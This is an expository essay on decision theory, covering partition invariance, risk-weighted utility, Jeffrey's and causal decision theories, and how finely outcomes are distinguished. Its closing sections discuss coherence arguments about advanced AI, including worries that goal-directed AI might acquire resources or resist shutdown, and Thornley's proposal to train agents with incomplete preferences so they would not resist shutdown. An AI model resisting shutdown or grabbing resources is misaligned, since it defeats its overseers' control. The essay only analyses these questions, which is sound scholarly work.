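The theorem does not quite refute Binmore, because his list includes only a weaker principle, that an option is better if it is better in *every* state. He could accept the tie between a and c, but that is hard to do, since c cannot turn out worse than a and might turn out better. Someone who rejects the tie needs a principled way of counting states. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but he expects that this would enormously increase the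 number of states.

### Merging under expected utility

An agent who already assigns probabilities to the states avoids the problem with duplicates. If she gives the second state a probability of 1/2 and splits it by a coin toss, each half gets 1/4, and the two halves together contribute as much to each option's expected utility as the original state did.

Merging requires more care, because the merged states may have different outcomes. Suppose an act yields utility u₁ in a state with probability p₁, and u₂ in a state with probability p₂. Merging them leaves every expected utility unchanged if the merged outcome has the value

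(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂).

This is the act's expected utility conditional on one or the other of the two states being true. Multiplying it by the merged state's probability, p₁ + p₂, gives the original sum.

In the omelette problem with the pizzeria, the merged outcome of breaking a rotten egg into the bowl should be worth (0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−2))/0.2 = 1. The bowl then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, the same as in the detailed table. The original table gave a different expected utility because it used −1 instead of 1, not because of a flaw in expected utility theory. The average also has to be conditional on the merged state. Savage's pseudo-microcosms could distort probabilities because they used one overall average for a prize in every state.

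### Risk-weighted utility

Some choices that many people find reasonable violate expected utility theory. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

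The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that permits both preferences. It orders an act's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and calculates

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …,

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃, and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. The sum starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. As Easwaran notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (2026), an outcome's weight depends on the chance of getting something strictly better as well as on its own probability.

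If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. If the three Allais prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, this agent has the popular preferences. She values the certain million at 1 and the first gamble at 0.9901, and she values the 10% chance of $5 million at 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million at 0.0121.

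The rule is not partition invariant. Let prize A be an even chance of 0 or 100. The cautious agent values it at 0.5² × 100 = 25. Now offer her an even chance of A or 100, where A's own draw is independent of the first. There are two ways to value this:

- *A as a single outcome worth 25.* The gamble is worth 25 + 0.5² × (100 − 25) = 43.75.
- *A unpacked.* The agent has a one-quarter chance of 0 and a three-quarters chance of 100, so the gamble is worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.25.

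If she can have 50 for certain instead, she should take it under the first calculation and refuse it under the second. An expected-utility maximiser values A at 50 and the gamble at 75 under both.

Merging is harmful here because the rule depends on the spread of outcomes, which merging changes. Treating A as an outcome changes the worst case from a one-quarter chance of getting nothing to a one-half chance of getting 25.

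### Can a risk-averse agent simplify her decisions?

Briggs argues that Buchak's rule deprives agents of a useful way to simplify decisions, because the value of one part of a gamble depends on the rest of the gamble. In the gamble above, A would have to be valued at about 41.7 to give the right answer, since 41.7 + 0.25 × (100 − 41.7) is about 56.25. In an even chance of A or 0, A would have to be valued at 25.

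In Briggs's example, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a topping, which may contain an additive. An expected-utility maximiser can replace the values of all the cursed states with their average, and do the same for the other states. Briggs says that Buchak's agent cannot do this, because the value of the cursed states depends on what happens in the other states.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that this is only partly true. The agent can divide the states into two groups and consider each separately if the groups are "contiguous", meaning that each contains every state whose utility lies strictly between the group's worst and best. The cursed states range from −50 to −30 and the others from 10 to 30, so the agent can divide the states by whether there is a curse. Dividing them by whether there is a topping does not work, because the utilities of the two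 groups overlap. Buchak suggests that this restriction may be an advantage, since the curse is what the buyer ought to be thinking about. She concedes that the value of a group does not separate into a probability and a utility, and that with more than two groups it can depend on how probable the other groups are.

Her reply shows that some simplification is possible, which weakens Briggs's practical objection but does not remove it. To tell whether two groups overlap, the agent still needs to know roughly what the best and worst cases are in each. Even when a group is contiguous, the agent cannot just replace it with the value it would have as a separate gamble, as the two values of A show.

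### Is a certain million certain?

Buchak accepts that her rule applies only to final outcomes, whose value to the agent does not depend on any further facts. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue that this undermines her treatment of the Allais problem. The million is a gamble on Buchak's own terms, because a person who takes it may still fall ill, lose it in a lawsuit or have an unexpectedly happy life.

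Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities. The curves for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are centred on 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the "certain" million is now worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900. The agent takes the gamble, and she still prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million, so she no longer has the Allais preferences.

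Raising x in r(p) = pˣ makes the agent more cautious, and she eventually prefers the million to the gamble. But by then she also prefers the 11% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 recovers the Allais preferences for x from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but the agent must then assign a probability of less than 1 in 10²³ to being worse off with the million than she would have expected to be without it.

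One of the two defences in Buchak (2017), *Replies to Commentators*, is that the curves should be lopsided. A million dollars will probably make life go very well, with a small chance that things turn out much worse. Life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance of being great. If the curves are lopsided in this way and $5 million is worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, the rule recovers the Allais preferences with a spread of up to 0.17.

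This helps less than it appears to, because 0.17 is the scale parameter of a skewed bell curve, and skewing a curve makes it narrower. With Buchak's skew, the standard deviation is about 0.106, close to the 0.1 that Thoma and Weisberg rejected. The chance that life with the million is no better than the average life without it is still only about one in three million.

Buchak's other defence is that people who consider the Allais problem accept its terms, as people do when they consider diverting a runaway trolley. They treat the million as a good with a fixed value and ignore everything else that might happen. The rule then correctly describes their reasoning, even if they would be wrong to reason the same way about real money. She notes that experimenters have found the same pattern of preferences when the prizes are grades or health outcomes, which are more plausibly valuable in themselves.

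This defence preserves the Allais problem as evidence that expected utility theory leaves something out. But it weakens the case for using Buchak's rule in ordinary decisions, where background risk is always present. Thoma and Weisberg point out that, by Buchak's own account, her rule and expected utility theory recommend much the same choices once outcomes include everything that matters. Someone who must use a simplified model would therefore do better to maximise expected utility, which gives the same answer in the simple and detailed models.

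A defender could instead follow the philosopher Edward McClennen and say that the agent decides what counts as an outcome. Thoma and Weisberg object that what she ultimately values would then change with the context. For example, the interest rate on a million dollars does not matter in the Allais problem, but it matters when she chooses a bank.

### Jeffrey's formula

Expected utility survived merging because the merged outcome had the right average value. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built this averaging into the theory. He did away with Savage's separate lists of states, outcomes and acts, and gave probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. If X is a proposition and the propositions Z form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true, the desirability of X is

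V(X) = Σ P(Z | X) · V(X and Z).

The formula holds for any partition. Gallow explains why in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, taking V(X) to be the average desirability of the possible worlds where X is true, weighted by their probabilities given X. Any partition sorts those worlds into groups. Averaging within each group and then averaging the results, weighted by each group's probability, gives the same number as averaging all the worlds at once.

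The cook can use the formula to evaluate the plan "I use the bowl, and order pizza if the omelette fails". Suppose the pizzeria is open with probability 0.75, whatever the state of the egg. If the cook divides the possibilities by the state of the egg, the plan is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. If he divides them by whether the pizzeria is open, the plan is worth 4.4 when it is open and 3.6 when it is closed, so its overall value is 0.75 × 4.4 + 0.25 × 3.6, which is also 4.2. Jeffrey can use this second division because "I use the bowl and the pizzeria is open" has a desirability even though it leaves the egg uncertain, whereas Savage could not use "open" and "closed" as states because neither settles what the cook will eat.

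The formula also allows partitions into states whose probabilities depend on the act. The smoker can divide the possibilities by how long he will live, since P(Z | X) lets the probability of a long life differ depending on whether he quits.

### Causal theories and their partitions

The probability of an outcome conditional on an act reflects how strongly the act indicates that outcome, which may differ from how much the act helps cause it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a clear box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because her choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and whatever is there, taking both yields $1,000 more. Jeffrey's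 formula assigns a higher value to taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there.

The obvious causal remedy is to use the plain probability of each state, P(S), instead of P(S | A). But Lewis observed that the resulting formula, Σ P(S) · V(A and S), depends on the partition. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, the agent thinks either prediction equally likely, and utility is measured in dollars. If the states are the two predictions, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", taking both boxes is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. In the extreme case, each state groups worlds of equal utility, and every act gets the same value.

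Lewis restricted the formula to partitions of *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a complete account of whether and how the agent's present act would affect each thing she cares about. In Newcomb's problem, the two possible predictions can serve as dependency hypotheses, but "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" cannot, because which of these is true depends on her choice.

Lewis thought that a dependency hypothesis could specify the chance that each act would give to each member of a *rich* partition. Gallow counts a partition as rich if V(A and S and K) = V(A and S) for every act A, state S and dependency hypothesis K. Given the act and the state, the result is equally good whatever else is true about what depends on what. "The pizzeria is open" does not belong to a rich partition for the cook, because the value of using the bowl when the pizzeria is open still depends on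 the egg.

This leaves Lewis's theory with privileged states, and it is why Joyce objected that it does not apply to the small-world decisions people face. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that any reasonable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant, and that causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of desirability to achieve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives his version of the formula, which in slightly different notation is

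U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) · U(A and S), where U(A and S) = Σ Pᴬ(W | S) · u(W).

Pᴬ is the agent's probability function supposing she were to do A. She obtains it by moving the probability of each world where she does not do A to nearby worlds where she does. This does not change the probabilities of things A would not affect, such as a prediction already made.

The formula works for any partition for the same reason Jeffrey's does: the weights on the states and the averages within them come from a single probability function, so the sum always equals the average of u(W) over all worlds. Lewis's difficulty arose from weighting the states by P while averaging within them by probabilities conditional on the act.

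| Formula | States: the two predictions | States: prediction right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | one box $990,000, both $11,000 | one box $990,000, both $11,000 |
| Plain probabilities | one box $500,000, both $501,000 | one box $990,000, both $11,000 |
| Joyce | one box $500,000, both $501,000 | one box $500,000, both $501,000 |

Partition invariance therefore does not settle who is right about Newcomb's problem, since Jeffrey's and Joyce's theories both have it and disagree. It rules out using the plain-probability formula with arbitrary states, because an agent could then justify either choice by choosing different states. Gallow shows that Lewis's and Joyce's theories agree under certain assumptions, including that there is a fact about what the chances would be if the agent did each act. The advantage of Joyce's theory is that an agent can start from whatever coarse states it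 has, though it still needs a view of what its acts would bring about. In *interventionist decision theory*, a modification of Lewis's theory, the agent gets that view from a causal model.

### The price of Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory is often called the Jeffrey-Bolker theory because the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. Each of Bolker's propositions divides into finer ones, so there is no complete list of states.

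One of his axioms, *averaging*, requires that if two propositions cannot both be true and the agent prefers the first, then "one or the other" ranks between them. Another, *impartiality*, gives a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, C is better, and no two of them can be true together. If "A or C" is as desirable as "B or C", then adding A as an alternative to C lowers desirability as much as adding B does, so A and B must be equally probable.

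These comparisons fix less than Savage's did. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and gives them desirabilities of −1 and 1, so that the average is 0. For every proposition X, define

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + ½V(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + ½V(X)).

Rain now has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2, while dry weather has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 2/3. The average is still 0. As long as every original desirability is above −2, the new functions satisfy Jeffrey's formula and rank all propositions as the old ones did. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine whether she gives rain a probability of 1/2 or 1/4.

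The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because then no change of this kind keeps all the probabilities positive. Joyce argues that the problem can be avoided in any case. A theorist could, for instance, also use the agent's judgements about which events are more likely. If she judges rain and dry weather equally likely, that rules out a probability of 1/4. But beliefs are then no longer derived from preferences alone, which was the attraction of Savage's approach. His unique probabilities also had a drawback, as the inflation bets showed.

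### Agents that model themselves

Some AI alignment researchers favour the Jeffrey-Bolker theory for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They call their position *subjective naturalism* and make two demands of a decision theory. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about itself. *Austerity* requires the model to leave out anything the agent considers impossible.

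Savage's theory meets neither demand. Acts are not events in it, so the cook cannot assign a probability to "I will break the egg into the bowl". It also requires the cook to have preferences over the impossible rows of the omelette table. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory puts propositions about the agent's acts, beliefs and surroundings in one system, which need not include impossible combinations. The researchers present it as a framework for describing beliefs and desires that works with either an evidential or a causal rule for choosing. They don't claim that it solves every problem for such agents.

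Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own acts. Isaac Levi held that deliberating about an act rules out predicting it, so someone who is still deciding has no degree of belief about what she will do. He rejected both Jeffrey's theory and Joyce's for allowing such beliefs. Joyce replied that a causal theory can do without them, but a deliberating agent may legitimately have them. He granted that one cannot measure them by offering bets, since a bet on an act may change how likely the agent is to do it.

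Austerity also prevents an agent from comparing an option it is certain it will not take with its other options. The proposition that it takes the option has probability zero, so the theory leaves that proposition's desirability undefined. To deliberate in this framework, an agent has to remain at least slightly unsure what it will choose.

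## How finely to distinguish outcomes

Jeffrey did without a separate list of outcomes, but much of decision theory still uses one. How finely a modeller distinguishes outcomes affects whether a person's choices count as consistent. Two choices may be inconsistent if both could lead to "nothing", but consistent if one of them could instead lead to "nothing, after throwing away a certain million". Theorists often defend the axioms by distinguishing outcomes more finely, but many distrust this defence because it works so easily.

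### Disappointment in the Allais problem

Savage analysed the Allais problem by turning the gambles into a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes below are twice as large as his.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

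A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D, but many people prefer A to B and D to C.

Savage was one of them when he first saw the problem. He then reasoned that his choice would matter only if one of the first eleven tickets came up. In that case, both situations offer the same choice between the smaller prize for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of the larger one. He preferred the smaller prize, so he switched from D to C. He compared his mistake to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the difference in price seems small, and then realises that he would not pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

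Other theorists keep both the popular choices and the principle by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and will be bitterly disappointed, whereas someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with disappointment" is a separate outcome from "nothing", B and D no longer give the same outcome on ticket 1, and the popular choices no longer violate the principle.

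This defence works only if the disappointment is bad enough. Suppose that winning nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility x, and that disappointment lowers utility by d. Then the expected utilities are 1 for A, 0.1x + 0.89 − 0.01d for B, 0.11 for C and 0.1x for D. The person prefers D to C if x is above 1.1, and A to B if d is above 10x − 11. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the disappointment must lower her utility by more than nine times the utility of $1 million, but if $5 million has only 1.2 times the utility, the disappointment need only lower it by more than the utility of $1 million.

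Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this redescription is incomplete. A person who chooses A and draws one of tickets 2–11 has missed $5 million, and may regret that too. If this regret lowers utility by r, then d must exceed 10x − 11 + 10r. The regret counts ten times as much as the disappointment because it can arise on ten tickets instead of one.

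They also object that the redescription saves the sure-thing principle only by making it irrelevant to the two choices. They would prefer an account in which applying the principle to the new outcomes leads someone who chose A to choose D. They looked for one in economists' formal theories of regret and disappointment, but found that these can preserve the principle or reproduce the Allais choices, not both.

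The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that he would keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. The condition on d is one simple constraint. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, had called this approach "utterly unpractical" for handling regret. Schwarz concedes that defining utility only over material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

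### Maurice's holidays

A finer list of outcomes can also remove a cycle in an agent's preferences. In an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. No utility function over these three outcomes fits his preferences, since it would have to give Rome a higher value than mountaineering, mountaineering a higher value than home, and home a higher value than Rome.

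The cycle disappears if "staying home after refusing the mountains" and "staying home after refusing Rome" count as different outcomes. Maurice can then rank the four outcomes, from best to worst, as home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains.

This ranking includes a preference between the two ways of staying at home. Maurice can never act on this preference, because each way includes the alternative he turned down, so nobody can offer him a choice between them. Broome calls such preferences non-practical.

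The ranking may still have practical implications. Suppose Maurice could quietly prevent a friend from inviting him to the mountains. If staying at home uninvited is as good as staying at home after refusing Rome, he should prevent the invitation, because he prefers staying at home after refusing Rome to mountaineering. If he welcomes the invitation instead, this is evidence against the proposed ranking. A defender of the ranking could reply that preventing the invitation is also cowardly, and add staying at home after doing so as a fifth outcome.

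The economist Amartya Sen has a similar example, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss. A guest offered two slices of cake takes the smaller, but when the host adds a third, larger slice, she takes the middle one. Her choices violate a basic condition that an option chosen from a larger menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Presumably she is avoiding the largest slice to be polite. If the outcomes are described as "taking the largest slice" and "taking the next largest", her choices are consistent.

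One can also keep the same descriptions of the slices and add the rule of politeness to the model. The economists Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of forbidden options for each menu. When there are two slices on the table, the middle one is on the list, so the guest does not violate a suitably revised condition by leaving it. Baccelli and Mongin accept that this approach can rescue the condition, though still only trivially.

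In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The case for a finer description is stronger here, because she learns from the second offer that her host keeps cocaine in the house, and tea with such a host is a different outcome from the one she had in mind when she accepted the first.

### How a theory becomes empty

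Savage saw that this kind of defence could go too far. He imagined a flier who risks his life on a stunt for no apparent reason. If the flier needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt is a form of advertising, and his choice is consistent with the theory. If he needs to prove his courage to himself, the theory is rescued again, though Savage thought "perhaps not so convincingly". At some point, anyone who offers such reinterpretations can be accused of "trying to save the theory by rendering it tautological".

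Savage did not think there could be a definite rule for when to stop distinguishing outcomes more finely. He pointed out that physicists have preserved the conservation of energy partly by defining new kinds of energy, although the law also expresses reliable facts about nature. As a rough test, the comparison suggests asking whether a new description has consequences for what the person does in other situations. A flier who does stunts to advertise to his colleagues should lose interest in them when nobody is watching. It is harder to say what he would do in other situations if he does them to prove his courage to himself.

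Sometimes the original description of the outcomes is wrong. One critic imagined a person who would rather live on army rations than on caviar, but who would choose, at every meal, a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of caviar. These preferences seem to violate the sure-thing principle, but the critic had treated two different sets of prizes as the same. Savage replied that a lottery at every meal almost always leads to a mixed diet, which is quite different from a year of nothing but caviar.

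The statistician Howard Raiffa complained that in the redescribed Allais problem "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that if theorists can interpret outcomes however they like, they can make any choices satisfy the axioms. No one could then use the theory to predict what people will do or to work out what they should do.

### When it is rational to care

Broome's remedy is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is reasonable for Maurice to mind being a coward, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise it counts as one, and his preferences are cyclical. The principle also rules out absurd defences of cyclical preferences, such as claiming that Rome is a different outcome when it is offered on a Tuesday.

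Broome's principle requires a judgement about which differences between outcomes are worth caring about before anyone can tell whether a set of preferences is consistent. The obvious objection is that decision theory was supposed to be about consistency alone. On a view associated with David Hume, reason can criticise a combination of preferences but not a single preference, however odd.

Broome accepted this and used it against Hume's followers. Unless they limit what a person may care about, transitivity rules out none of the choices Maurice could actually make. But if they set such limits, they concede that reason can criticise individual preferences.

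Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" is ambiguous here. In the thin sense, the guest's choice of cake only has to fit her aim of being polite, while the thick sense also requires that politeness be appropriate in the circumstances, and perhaps justified as a social practice. Decision theorists mostly use the thin sense, which avoids assuming substantive values but rules out much less as irrational.

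The philosopher James Dreier objects that a preference could be rational without being the one that motivates the person. Maurice may not mind being a coward and may just be confused, in which case it would be wrong to excuse him by citing a concern that somebody else might have had. This suggests distinguishing two outcomes only if the person actually prefers one to the other, and Dreier proposes asking the person whether they distinguish the two.

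Maurice could easily answer that question, but someone facing the Allais problem might not be able to. She may say she would regret choosing B but have no view on whether "nothing" is one outcome or two. Baccelli and Mongin still think actual preferences are the best guide, and would use Broome's principle as a charitable assumption when asking the person is impractical or unnecessary.

If we distinguish outcomes according to people's actual preferences, the theory gives us no grounds to criticise someone who sincerely cares about Tuesdays. We can still criticise someone whose preferences are cyclic even though she insists that staying at home is the same outcome whatever she turned down. This limited role may not be enough to answer Allais, who was describing how a rational man would choose, as Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox*. Defending the axioms against him by appealing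 to disappointment requires arguing that the disappointment is reasonable, which brings back Broome's question.

### Outcomes that cannot occur in every state

Finer outcomes also cause a technical problem for Savage. His proof relies on *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state. Some of the impossible rows in the omelette problem are constant acts, such as the one that yields a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. The more an outcome includes about the circumstances in which it arises, the less sense a constant act makes. For example, an act that yields "nothing, despite a good chance of winning" on every ticket is contradictory, because a gamble that yields nothing on every ticket offers no chance of winning.

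Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, give the example of a traveller who finds at the airport that her flight has been cancelled. In that state, she cannot arrive by plane at the scheduled time. She may be able to imagine a miracle that gets her there on time, but Savage's theory requires her to rank the miracle alongside real possibilities. Gaifman and Liu consider this requirement unrealistic even for an idealised agent with unlimited powers of logic and calculation.

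Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent is not indifferent between them. Utilities then exist for every outcome that some act could produce in an event to which the agent assigns positive probability. The agent's preferences among acts with finitely many possible outcomes follow expected utility. Gaifman and Liu leave open whether the result extends to acts with infinitely many outcomes, but argue that a theory of real decisions does not need such acts.

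Two such acts can let us measure the value of an outcome that is possible only in some states. Suppose the traveller could receive either a large prize, worth 1, or a small prize, worth 0, in any state. She compares two plans that have the same result if the flight is cancelled. If the flight operates, one plan gets her there by plane, while the other gives her the large prize with probability 0.7 and the small one otherwise. If she is indifferent between the plans, arriving by plane is worth 0.7, and she has not had to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight.

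Some imaginary acts remain, because the theory still allows one to combine one act's outcomes in some states with another's in the rest. In the omelette problem, the cook's three acts produce three different outcomes if the egg is good and three others if it is rotten, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations instead of Savage's 36. (Both totals leave out the two constant acts.) A cook who knew before acting whether the egg was good could perform all nine. The agent also needs two outcomes whose value is the same in every state, and the inflation bets showed that these are hard to find.

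Combining acts causes more trouble when an outcome depends on the rest of the gamble. For example, an act that combines option B's outcomes on tickets 1–11 with option D's on tickets 12–100 pays exactly what D pays. But on ticket 1 it includes disappointment at having given up a certain million, while on tickets 12–100 it yields nothing without that disappointment. No one could perform this act, even with perfect foresight, because the outcome on ticket 1 requires that a certain million was available and the outcomes on tickets 12–100 require that it wasn't.

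Yet the sure-thing principle applies to the combined act. Someone who prefers A to B must prefer C to the combined act. With the utilities above, this again requires d to be greater than 10x − 11. So the principle still constrains the preferences of a person who includes disappointment in her outcomes, but only through an option that nobody could offer her.

### A utility function for any behaviour

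Some writers on AI safety argue that highly capable AI systems will act like expected-utility maximisers because they will avoid *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument relies on supposed theorems that an agent risks pursuing a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, sets out this argument and criticises it.

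The standard illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to stay at home. He pays a pound to exchange it for a ticket to go mountaineering, another to exchange that for a ticket to Rome, and a third to exchange that for a ticket to stay at home. He now has the same kind of ticket he started with and is three pounds poorer. But this is a loss only if staying at home after the trades is the same outcome as staying at home before them.

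In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that if outcomes are complete histories, every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy, meaning a rule that specifies an action after every possible history of observations and actions.
2. Give the agent one point whenever it takes the action that the policy specifies, and no points when it takes any other action.
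3. Let the utility of a complete history be the total number of points. Over a fixed number of steps, T, an agent that follows the policy gets T points whatever happens in the world. An agent that departs from it gets fewer.
4. Following the policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever probabilities the agent assigns.

The proof needs a small repair if actions can affect how long the agent runs. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at step 3, for a total of three points. If it stayed on instead, it would lose one point but could then earn many more by following the policy's later instructions. The problem is solved if the agent gets no further points once it departs from the policy.

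A robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximiser by this standard, since one can assign a point of utility to every twitch. The utility function does not explain the robot's behaviour, because one has to know what the robot will do before writing the function down. This is an extreme case of Savage's tautology, because the outcomes include everything the agent has ever observed and done, whereas Maurice's included just the one alternative he had refused.

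The proof does not make the axioms trivial, because an agent could still have inconsistent preferences among hypothetical gambles whose prizes are complete histories. But a history includes the choices that led to it, so the agent could never face many of these gambles, just as Maurice could never face a choice between his two ways of staying at home. An observer who sees only what the agent does cannot show that its preferences are inconsistent.

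AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the point that coherence therefore does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent consistently does whatever makes certain results more likely. Many worries about advanced AI, such as that it will acquire resources or resist being switched off, are about goal-directed agents. The twitching robot, by contrast, has no use for resources. Shah's argument shows that such worries need support from something other than the axioms, not that they are mistaken.

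### Restricting the outcomes

A natural reply is that the argument only concerns utilities that depend on the state of the world at a given moment. Under that restriction, Maurice's three trades are a loss, and a robot cannot value twitching for its own sake. But the restriction is hard to justify, because the theorems apply to whatever outcomes the agent cares about, and people care about more than how things end up. They value keeping promises, being polite and having earned what they own.

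Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, notes that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is not the victim of a money pump, because she may have wanted to spend time in Paris. Grace still argues against Shah's conclusion. Even if coherence is compatible with any behaviour, an agent with conflicting aims can do better by its own standards by making them consistent, so it is under pressure to pursue goals more systematically. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about results to some extent, but the pressure would not make the twitching robot start caring about them.

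Other defenders of the argument say that training provides the restriction. If developers reward an AI system for what it achieves, training will tend to eliminate strategies that waste effort going round in circles, even if some peculiar utility function would rationalise them. This is a much better reason to expect goal-directed behaviour than the axioms. But it is a claim about how people build AI systems and how training shapes them, and it may be true of only some systems.

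One could instead require the utility function to be simple. Even with only two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 10³⁰ histories of 50 steps, so no real machine could store a separate utility for each. This requirement rules out most arbitrary policies, but not the twitching robot's, which can be described in a sentence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* takes an intermediate approach. It starts with preferences over histories and adds an axiom that allows a reward at each step to represent them.

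### Avoiding money pumps without maximising

Thornley's objection arises even if everyone agrees on a coarse list of outcomes. He argues that no theorem shows agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies if they fail to maximise expected utility. Results like Savage's start from axioms about preference and don't establish whether violating those axioms leads to dominated strategies.

Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between A and B or between B and A−. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between B and A− would prefer A to B. The agent might trade A for B and then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with.

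The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses to trade B for A−. A common complaint about agents who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan is that the plan may require them to act against their preferences. This agent never has to, since it has no preference between B and A−.

Money pumps for cycles also don't justify all of transitivity. They give an agent a reason to avoid cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. No utility function represents its preferences either.

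Thornley's agent decides whether to trade B for A− partly based on what it has already turned down, so its behaviour depends on its history. Shah's proof supplies a utility function over histories that the agent's policy maximises. If the outcomes are just A, A− and B, no utility function captures the agent's preferences, yet it avoids the money pump. So if the argument about capable agents treats complete histories as outcomes, its conclusion is true of every agent and doesn't help predict what a capable one will do. Coarser outcomes make the conclusion informative, but then avoiding dominated strategies is not enough to establish it.

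In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) also examines the argument that an agent that avoids exploitation will act as if it maximises expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks that understanding why can still help people model advanced AI.

Thornley later proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences as a safety measure. The agents would have preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths. Such an agent could still prefer doing its task well to doing it badly in the same amount of time. Being switched off shortens its history, so it would have no preference between being switched off and continuing to run. Thornley hopes that it would therefore not give up anything to prevent a shutdown.

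## Framing experiments and the case for description invariance

Thornley's agent lacks a preference between some options without being indifferent between them. The same possibility matters in an older debate about whether it is irrational to choose differently when only the description of the options changes. The principle of *description invariance*, also called extensionality, forbids choosing differently in such cases.

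A *framing effect* is a change in judgement or choice caused by redescribing the same option or outcome. Psychologists mostly study two kinds. In *attribute framing*, people judge one thing described by one figure, such as beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". In *risky-choice framing*, they choose between a certain result and a gamble, and the experimenter describes both options as gains or both as losses. Some defences of people who show these effects work much better for one kind than for the other.

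### Why wording should not matter

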